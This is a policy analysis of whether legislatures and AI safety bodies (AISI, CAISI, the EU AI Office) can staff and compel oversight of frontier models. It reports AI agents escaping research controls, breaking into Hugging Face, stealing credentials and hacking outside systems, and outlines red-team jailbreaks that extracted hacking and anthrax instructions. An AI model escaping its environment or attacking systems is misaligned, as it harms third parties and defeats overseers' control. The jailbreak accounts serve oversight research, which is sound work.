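In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), sent on 19 November, think tanks of differing politics asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under the existing law while Congress debates reforms. That is about 42% of OTA's last full-year budget, which they put at $48 million in today's dollars. They want an office that could tell members within weeks whether a safety evaluation is reliable.

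An office that already employed people who knew the subject could identify the weak points in a system card in a two-week answer, but that answer could not replace new tests of the model. The 1972 Act also forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, so under existing law the office would probably have to rely on contractors, or on a body such as CAISSI, to test a model. The board's subpoena power could matter more, because it would give a small advisory office a possible way to obtain a developer's records, which AISI lacks despite its much larger technical staff. Issuing a subpoena would require a majority of the board, which is split equally between the parties, so if the parties disagreed, at least one member would have to vote against their own side.

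### What GAO and CRS supply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) now does the work closest to OTA's. In 2019 it set up a science, technology assessment and analytics team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to between 100 and 140. By September 2025 the team had published nearly 40 technology assessments, a much faster rate than before. GAO assessed AI in general in 2018 and its use in drug development in 2019. The team also advises members and their staff directly and writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents in September 2025. In November 2024 it began a series of reports on emerging technologies. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says the agency can meet "almost any congressional S&T need".

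CRS works faster than GAO's technology team and has more people. In 2020 it had about 600 staff, roughly 320 of them analysts and lawyers, and answered most requests within hours, days or weeks. A member who wants to know how two AI bills differ can ask CRS in confidence. CRS has experts in many scientific fields, but it has no legal duty to carry out technology assessments and little experience doing so. In 1999 it spread most of its science specialists across its other divisions. Blair thinks this weakened its coverage of science policy, but CRS's managers thought the coverage improved as a result.

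Critics say that GAO works like an auditor. Michael McCord, a member of the NAPA panel, told a House hearing in 2019 that GAO is designed to look backward, whereas a technology assessment has to look ahead. Others complained around then that GAO offered few policy options and had too little expertise of its own. GAO's output has since increased, which partly answers them. The signatories of R Street's letter still think that GAO's culture and mission will prevent it from replacing OTA, but they give no example of a question about AI that it answered badly. Neither GAO's nor CRS's published work on AI includes testing frontier models, so both depend largely on what developers and other agencies disclose about them.

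Placing technology assessment in a bigger agency has not protected it from politics either. In 2025 a House bill would have cut GAO's budget by 49%, and GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance and curtail the scientific work. Congress did not make that cut, but in 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28, along party lines, to cut GAO by about a quarter, to $611.9 million, as Roll Call reported. The committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* says this would eliminate over 1,000 jobs. The same bill would stop GAO from suing over money that the president withholds, which suggests that the technology team could lose staff because of a dispute over audits that has little to do with science.

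### Who reads the advice

More reports will not help members who have no time to read them or nobody to explain them. NAPA found in 2019 that only 17 of the 535 members of Congress (about 3%) had a background in a field related to science and technology policy, not counting medical professionals. A 20-member committee chosen at random from Congress would have a roughly even chance of including none of them. Four elections have followed that count, but the number would have to grow several times over to make such backgrounds common. In 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo of California said that Congress must "dramatically increase" its base of knowledge to legislate well on AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

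Members therefore depend on their staff. Lenhart describes how committee staffs have shrunk, and NAPA found that personal offices spend more of their fixed budgets answering constituents, which leaves fewer people for policy. Fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices fill some of the gap.

Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" in 2019 and concluded that the main problem was the gap between the advice it receives and the advice it can absorb. NAPA reached a similar view and proposed a congressional science adviser who would help committees recruit technical staff, but Congress did not create the post. On this evidence, a revived OTA would be most useful to members who already had someone in their own office who could ask it good questions. The two-week deadline would help, because a short answer to a member's own question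 is easier to use than a 200-page report.

### Offices that survived in Europe

Britain and Germany set up similar bodies while OTA was open, and both still operate. The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with private donations, so members of Parliament had seen its work before Parliament took over the cost in 1993. Parliament made the office permanent in 2001. POST serves both chambers, and its board includes members of each as well as outside scientists. It is much smaller than OTA was and is best known for its four-page briefings, which outside experts review and which are short enough for any member to read before a debate.

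Germany's office, known as TAB, opened in 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it for the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, under a renewable five-year contract. Representatives of all the parliamentary groups choose the topics, normally by consensus, so opposition parties help set the programme and are likely to have some use for the results. TAB writes long studies, as OTA did, but it can also work quickly. In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, it published a detailed paper on the technology.

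Denmark's experience suggests that a parliamentary system does not by itself protect such offices. The Danish Board of Technology had an international reputation for involving ordinary citizens in its assessments, a practice that OTA's critics thought OTA should have adopted. In 2011 Denmark decided to end the board's public funding, and the board continued as a private foundation.

Two offices that survived and two that closed are too few to establish a cause, but they fit the explanation that an office lasts when members of every party can use it routinely. If that is right, letting any member put questions to a new OTA would be the reform most likely to help it. The 2019 version of the revival bill would also have let any member request a full assessment, while leaving the office to decide which ones to carry out. With 535 members able to make requests and perhaps a few dozen staff, the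 office would have had to refuse many requests, and each refusal might have lost it some support.

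## Can governments hire people who understand frontier models?

A congressional office that promised to judge a safety evaluation within weeks would need staff who understand frontier models, but developers pay such people far more than a legislature could. Britain's AISI, the American CAISI and the EU AI Office have been competing for them since 2023 or 2024. AISI has hired the most, although it too can pay only a fraction of what developers offer.

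### What the three bodies have to spend

AISI receives £66 million per financial year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from May, reports that the government has backed AISI with £360 million, or about $480 million, while CAISSI would get about $10 million in 2026. The £360 million is presumably a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at the current rate, so the almost fifty-fold gap between the two figures probably overstates the difference in annual funding.

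In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 45% if spread over four years, and nearly double it if spread over two.

Annual budgets are the fairer comparison. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. At the exchange rate in the New York Times article, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, so the fraction is closer to a ninth. CAISSI received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), which uses the centre's earlier name.

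Members of both parties support funding CAISSI. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte had proposed raising that to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, he repeated that the right figure was probably close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, has also asked for more funding for the centre, according to ABC News. If Congress accepted Obernolte's figure, CAISSI would have slightly more to spend each year than AISI has now.

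The EU AI Office falls between the two. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, put its funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million), less than half the £100 million AISI started with. No time period is given for either sum, so the comparison is loose. The Office's money must also cover well over a hundred responsibilities, many of which have nothing to do with testing models.

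### How many people work on frontier models

Transformer reported that AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times article puts its total workforce at roughly 100, but that figure appears to count only technical staff. Several of the best-known staff came from developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, runs the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He chose that job over one at a technology company in San Francisco.

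CAISI is much smaller, with a budget of $10 million. AISI's £66 million works out to about $350,000 for each of its 250 employees, including computing, grants and offices. At that rate, CAISI's budget would support about 28 people, perhaps ten of them technical. The real number could be higher, since CAISI may share staff and equipment with the rest of NIST and may spend less on grants, but it would be hard to run anything like AISI on $10 million.

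The EU AI Office has grown steadily but more slowly than it hoped, taking about two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*). That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, only 30 of whom were working on the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of 160. It seems to have missed that target, since some months into 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Parliament that it had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

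Few of these people examine frontier models. Only one of the Office's six units is called AI Safety, and the others work on subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's figure of 36 dates from late July, just before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times found about 40 people in the unit in late September. The three figures probably describe the same group, counted at different times or in different ways.

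It is less clear how many more are coming. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but that number is so close to the size of the existing unit that it may refer to people already there. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes 40 contract posts in two units, which the Commission had advertised but not yet filled. Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported an earlier plan to hire 53 people for additional duties under the AI Act, including a sandbox for companies to try out products under supervision, so new staff at the Office may not all work on frontier models.

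### The request for 160

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the team of 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from September. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, attributes the figure of 160 to an earlier report by the think tank Pour Demain, which compared the Office's expected staff and budget with its enforcement duties and recommended at least that many people.

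The signatories want 160 people supervising general-purpose models, about 124 more than the Office has doing that work now. The Office's total staff of 140 includes people with other duties, so subtracting it from 160 would understate the increase as 20.

Christoph does not explain the calculation behind the figure of 160. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The present team of 36 has 1.3 people for each signatory, and a team of 160 would have about six. Six people could include a cyberattack specialist, a biologist, a lawyer and somebody who can run the tests, while one or two could do little more than read the company's documents. But many of the signatories do not train frontier models, so even the present team could spend most of its time on the four or five companies that matter most.

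That arithmetic makes 160 look reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it doesn't clearly favour 160 over 100 or 250. Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the Act within a year, and he was writing in 2024, before the most capable models of 2026 existed. The number also has to be weighed against the fact that its source, Pour Demain, campaigns for strict enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes another open letter, from November 2026, in which Pour Demain and other organisations urged European leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their models.

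The Office would have to add about 31 people a year, beyond replacing everyone who left, to get from 36 to 160 in four years. It has grown that fast before, from 85 to 125 in less than a year, but many of those recruits did not need to know how to test a frontier model.

### What a researcher gives up

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). According to its *Careers* page, the salaries in its technical job advertisements combine a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The EU AI Office advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025. CAISI recruits people with experience equivalent to certain grades on the main US federal pay scale, which has a maximum of a little under $200,000.

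Technical staff at leading developers can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer, and a few packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1 million package is about 5 times AISI's maximum salary, 8 times the highest salary the EU Office advertised and 18 times the lowest. Many of AISI's staff turned down packages of several million dollars, according to The New York Times. An offer of $3 million a year is about 15 times AISI's maximum, and somebody who turned it down for two years on that salary would forgo around $5.6 million.

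Benefits barely narrow the pay gap. AISI adds 28.97% of base salary to an employee's pension. Only part of the £145,000 is base salary, but even if all of it were, the contribution would be worth about $56,000, and a seven-figure package would still be at least four times as large as the salary and pension combined.

Shares widen the pay gap further and make it unpredictable. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the choice "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. A $100,000 holding could have grown to as much as $22.5 million over that period, before dilution from new shares. Few governments could compensate anyone for such a loss, and a rule against holding shares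 in developers will cost recruits more the better the industry does.

No public body will match these sums. Paying a team of 100 people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is more than AISI's entire budget and roughly the full amount Obernolte wants for CAISSI. Governments can therefore hire only researchers who will accept much lower pay, so recruitment depends on how many such people exist and what they want besides money.

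### Why AISI hired faster

The three bodies offer different bargains to the people who might accept that loss.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on frontier models | Over 100 technical (2026) | Perhaps 10 technical (estimate from budget) | About 40 in safety unit (September 2026) |
| Funding | £66 million a year, about $88 million (2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | €46.5 million, about $55 million, period unstated (2025) |
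| Highest ordinary pay | About $195,000 (May 2026) | Probably just under $200,000 | About $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Almost all nationalities | As a rule, US citizens | EU citizens |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary | Compulsory since August 2026 |

Low pay is the usual explanation for the EU Office's difficulties, though AISI's salaries are also uncompetitive. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other field but "don't compete" in this one. The best-paid technical staff in London and Brussels may take home fairly similar amounts, because British income tax and national insurance take nearly 40% of a £145,000 salary, leaving about $120,000, while EU staff pay very little tax. Pay probably matters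 more in lower-paid posts, since a researcher offered $55,000 can earn more at a university or a non-profit without working for a developer.

Pay explains even less of the difference between AISI and CAISI, whose maximum salaries are almost the same. Kratsios told Congress, no doubt correctly, that it is hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in industry. But CAISI's first problem is the number of jobs it can offer, because a centre with $10 million cannot pay for a hundred technical staff, however many people apply.

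Citizenship rules seem to better explain the trouble in Brussels. The EU Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure, apparently political rather than legal, to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. AISI can hire almost anyone for a technical job and sponsor a visa. Xander Davies, for example, could not have held the equivalent post in Brussels. Although the EU has several times Britain's population, Siddhi Pal, who studies AI workers at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small", and that those in demand often move to the United States or to cities such as London, Paris and Barcelona. AISI can also hire EU citizens who live in London, so the EU Office has to compete with it for the only people it is allowed to hire.

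AISI's openness is limited because some roles need security vetting, according to its advertisements. The two most common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An American who arrives to work on the risks of biological weapons may therefore have to wait for access to some of the most relevant material.

The EU Office has also been slow to hire. Hiring takes several months, and candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. The delays were worst for senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were still vacant at least nine months later. Such vacancies probably slow other hiring too,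 because researchers like to know whom they will work for. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser by the time enforcement began. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* called talent the Office's main bottleneck and argued that it needed top scientists at every level. The Office has also sought outside technical help in assessing the risks of models through a €9 million tender, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

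AISI has hired quickly even though its technical candidates face one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. Hogarth attributes this speed to the institute's design, which freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy so that it could operate like a startup. He is not a neutral source, but the institute did reach about 90 technical staff in less than two years.

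CAISI can also skip some of the usual hiring steps. One of its job notices for technical staff relies on a special authority to hire directly where candidates are in severely short supply. Appointments can run for up to four years, and new recruits may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends automatically unless officials certify in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". CAISI therefore offers little of the job security that normally attracts people to government work. Candidates have probably also noticed that its new director stayed only days in April 2026.

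The remaining attractions are mission and access to models, which AISI emphasises. It promises researchers a chance to influence how governments handle frontier AI, freedom from product deadlines, and opportunities to publish. It has priority access to the UK's public supercomputing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion, and can test several companies' models before release. University scientists generally lack both the computing power and the models, while developers' employees see only their own company's unreleased models. AISI may well be one of the best places in the world to work for a researcher who wants to know how the leading systems compare.

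Influence is harder to explain as an attraction, because AISI, unlike the EU Office, has no legal power over developers. Researchers who wanted such power should have preferred Brussels, yet at least two members of the Office moved to AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early recruit to the Office's safety unit, had previously moved from AISI to the Office. The 2025 moves are not a fair test of whether legal power attracts researchers, because the Office did not yet have its powers. The 40 posts that the Commission has now advertised are a better test, since the salaries and citizenship rule are unchanged. If compulsory access and the power to fine attract technical people, these posts should be easier to fill than the earlier ones were.

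There are only three bodies, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to measure how much each explanation contributes. The evidence about motives comes almost entirely from employers and people who took the jobs, so we know little about why others turned them down. Still, citizenship rules and slow hiring could explain the EU's difficulties at least as well as low pay could, and the Commission has the power to improve the first two. CAISI's difficulties start with a budget that Congress has left unchanged for three years.

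### People who leave

AISI's recruits tend to describe the work as a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase about the people he would like CAISSI to attract. Such stints are temporary, and AISI's careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. AISI's general description of the institute still names Irving as chief scientist but lists Chris Summerfield as research director, so at least that post had been filled. The director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, is interim. CAISSI has also lost staff, in addition to its directors.

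Two senior departures are too few to show how long the average researcher stays, but the average stay strongly affects how many people a public body must hire. If AISI's 100 technical staff stay for three years on average, it has to recruit about 33 people a year to remain the same size, or 50 if they stay for two. With an average stay of three years, a team of 160 at the EU Office would need about 53 recruits a year, which is more than the whole safety unit today.

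Short stays have an advantage, because a steady supply of recruits from developers would keep a public body's interactional expertise from fading. But when people leave, the body loses institutional knowledge that new recruits cannot bring, such as which of last year's tests turned out to be faulty and how a particular company tends to answer questions. A body that relies on short stays probably also needs some people who stay for ten years, and it is harder to see why a gifted researcher would do that for a fifth of the pay or less.

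### State offices

American states are about to start competing for these experts. New York's law on frontier developers creates an office to oversee them inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois divides the work between its Attorney General and its emergency managers. These agencies' expertise is in other areas, such as insolvency, fraud and floods. To understand a safety framework for a frontier model, they will have to hire people whom AISI and CAISI also want, or persuade one of those bodies to help.

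Governments may not need many people who understand frontier models. An office that receives published frameworks and incident reports can do part of its job with lawyers and a handful of people who have interactional expertise. But if a state employs only two such people and one leaves for a developer, it loses half its technical competence.

European national governments have the same problem. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that paid better. He added that even the solvent states might hesitate to act against AI companies they were investing in. There is a case for having one well-staffed body per continent oversee frontier models, as the EU has largely done, and letting smaller offices use its results.

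### Six days with Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known work dates from April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public because the company feared it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star.

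AISI could move quickly because most of the work was already done. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Creating the test required designing the network, defining each step and finding out how long a person needs. Once the test exists, the same team can give it to the next model in days. A regulator that began recruiting on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and hired at the same pace as Brussels, would still have had no employees in the summer.

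AISI published six days after the announcement, though it may have had the model for longer. The speed is still impressive. OTA needed a year or more for a full study, and the American centre, which ought to be AISI's equal, had stopped publishing its assessments of models by August, when members of Congress began to ask why. Outsiders cannot use what its staff have learned since then or judge how good it is.

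The test gave governments an account of the model's abilities from someone other than its developer, which is the main thing supporters of public experts hoped for. Producing that account took contributory expertise, because AISI's staff had to run the attacks themselves. But the test dealt with what a model can do, which is easier to establish than whether it is safe. Publishing the results also did not decide whether the public would get the model, because Anthropic had already announced that it would not release it to them.

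AISI's other work has had a more direct effect on developers. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give advice on hacking. In another session, they used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it produced instructions for making anthrax. AISI says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes the results to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back. Davies thinks this has made their systems stronger. Outsiders find such gaps too. Academics in Italy recently got instructions for a bomb out of a model by asking in verse, but they could not examine a model before its release or brief the government on it in confidence.

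After the news about Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Virkkunen answered with the number of staff in the safety unit. She could also point out that Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that access would become compulsory in August where the Office needed it. AISI had published its results weeks earlier, although it had no legal right to see the model. It had the staff and tests ready, and Anthropic had agreed to give it access.

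## Can officials check what developers tell them?

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models with the developer's permission, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview. The developer holds the model, its training records and its test results, and largely decides how much to share. Skilled officials can find weaknesses in what they receive, but they cannot ask about something they don't know exists.

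### Where officials get their information

System cards are the most detailed public source on most models, but the developer chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and writes the conclusions. A card normally accompanies a release, so officials may get nothing comparable about a model that a company uses only in its own research. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face attributes most of it to an "internal-only research model" and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

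Where a law requires a safety framework, it lists the subjects the framework must cover, and the developer writes the content. The law also defines which incidents must be reported, but the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and is often the only party that knows the event happened.

Access before release is more informative, but each company grants it separately. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model, but a Commission spokesman could not yet say whether Anthropic would do the same, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Even AISI cannot demand more than companies offer, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their top models, The Star reports. AISI may therefore find that a model refuses to help with a weapon, but not know whether the developer trained it on questions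 very like those in the test. If the developer did, the refusals would be poor evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

Legislators can ask for testimony. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, members of the US Congress demanded testimony from the heads of AI companies, according to OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Testimony is harder to slant than a company blog post, because a committee chooses the questions and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress commits a crime. But a witness can give a vague answer to a vague question, and a member needs some technical knowledge to notice. Regulators who testify may know little more than the legislators do. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the director of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament in May that she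 hoped Anthropic would have taken every precaution if it released Mythos to the public.

Whistleblowers are officials' main source of inside information that a company's management does not control. California's law protects employees who report serious risks, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Gao lists two other channels, one for complaints from the public and one for businesses that build products on someone else's model. However, a whistleblower sees only part of a company's work and may misjudge it. Officials who receive a leaked test result still have to work out whether it is alarming, and may be unable to ask the company about it without exposing the person who sent it.

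Officials have the most control when they run their own tests. Once a model is on sale, they can pay for access like any other customer. ABC News compares this to the US road safety agency crashing cars into walls and publishing the results. But a public model has safeguards that may hide some of its abilities, and by then other customers already have it. To test a model earlier, or without the safeguards, officials need the developer's help.

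Such tests can reveal things the developer does not know. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that outside testers, including AISI, had seen further incidents in their own tests. The developer of the model in AISI's case said it looked forward to working with the institute "to learn more about this incident". The episode was awkward for AISI, which has since been building tighter controls on its test agents' internet access and a system to block malicious agents as they act.

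Journalists, victims and independent researchers have been surprisingly important in bringing incidents to light. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Independent researchers also uncovered the RubyGems incident, in which they say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in an online software registry. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest, Euractiv reports. Outsiders can find only what leaves traces on the open internet. A failure that stays inside a developer's systems will probably remain unknown unless the developer or one of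 its employees reports it.

### What the law can compel

The EU has the broadest powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an interface or to the source code. The Commission can use Article 92 when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate an EU-wide risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can fine a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access.

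The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those do not resolve its concerns, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It sent its first formal letters on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found them less simple than the title suggested. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties to assess risks, secure their models and report incidents.

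OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office's response is modest evidence of competence, because somebody there had to read the documents and notice what was missing.

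When officials make a formal request, the developer still writes the answers. If a company says its test environment is secure, officials can ask for the design and the logs. To find out whether a model can escape it, they would have to test the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act or have evaluators inside the company.

American states have narrower powers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties that clearly covers a model like the one in the Hugging Face case, though the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027,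 with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois adds its private audits.

| Arrangement | What the developer must supply | What officials can demand beyond that | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, risk assessments | Any information needed to check compliance, access to the model | "Without undue delay" |
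| California SB 53 | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk | No power to test the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework and related disclosures | No power to test the model | 72 hours |
| US federal agreements | What the company agrees to | Nothing under the agreements | None |
| AISI | What the company agrees to | Nothing | None |

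The maximum EU fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of that company's revenue, and New York's is the same for a first violation. A company that feared bad publicity might prefer paying the state fine to disclosing an embarrassing incident.

The federal arrangements are voluntary, but the government can pressure companies in other ways. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their release, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the German broadcaster DW. A president can order agencies to review models, but needs authority from Congress to make companies hand them over. Companies may cooperate anyway, because the government is a large customer and controls exports. This pressure can work, but outsiders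 cannot easily tell what the officials saw or why they were satisfied.

In September, after the summer's incidents, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Without monitoring, officials will learn of a broken promise only if the company or an outsider tells them. Britain also relies on voluntary testing. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough, according to Reuters.

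### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these arrangements because both Hugging Face and OpenAI have published detailed accounts. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the main dates from a talk OpenAI gave in August, so the timeline before 16 July relies entirely on OpenAI's account.

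- **May to early July:** OpenAI's agents repeatedly got round the controls on its research systems. On 4 July they caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and told the software's maker.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had already gone to the police, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected.
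- **19 July:** OpenAI discovered that agents had also attacked its own infrastructure, and began cancelling the stolen credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **31 July:** Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public.
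- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report.

The EU officials' statement of 31 July, reported by Foo (2026) for Reuters, contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The officials had an interest in appearing well informed, but Euractiv also reports that the company formally notified the AI Office of the breach. Benifei sits in the Parliament, which would not have received a private message to the Commission, so he may well have learned of the breach from the blog post himself.

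However, OpenAI identified its models as the attackers on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it could have given the Commission little more than a day's notice unless it had mentioned the trouble on its own systems earlier. Benifei's complaint is therefore probably wrong about the sequence but right about the EU's dependence, since no public body discovered OpenAI's role. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI traced its source.

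It is less clear when American officials learned of OpenAI's role. The FBI declined to comment in the days after the announcement (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal a separate incident, in which one of its agents got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June.

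Strict deadlines would not have brought news of the break-in any sooner. If the state laws had applied and their deadlines had run from 20 July, reports would have been due by 23 July in New York (72 hours) and 4 August in California (15 days), both after OpenAI's announcement. A report on the 4 July outage would have been much more useful. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have reached officials by 7 July, nine days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Officials had no opportunity to spot these signs, though they might have missed them too.

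An outage inside one company would rarely count as a serious incident under any of these laws. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, goes a little further by covering near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code mentions them three times, while the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks, and may have to reassess their framework or update a model's report because of them, but they don't have to report them to the AI Office as they happen. Requiring signatories to send the Office a simple log of near misses might therefore be more useful than shortening the deadline for reporting disasters. The Office would need staff to read the log, and most entries would presumably be trivial.

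Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the break-in. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules, but Bastians and Herbosch disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement strengthens the case for reporting because that model has been released in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, has pointed out. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test its models on Hugging Face. If Küsters is right, a developer need not report such accidents during the months when only it has access to its most capable model. MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models still in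 testing.

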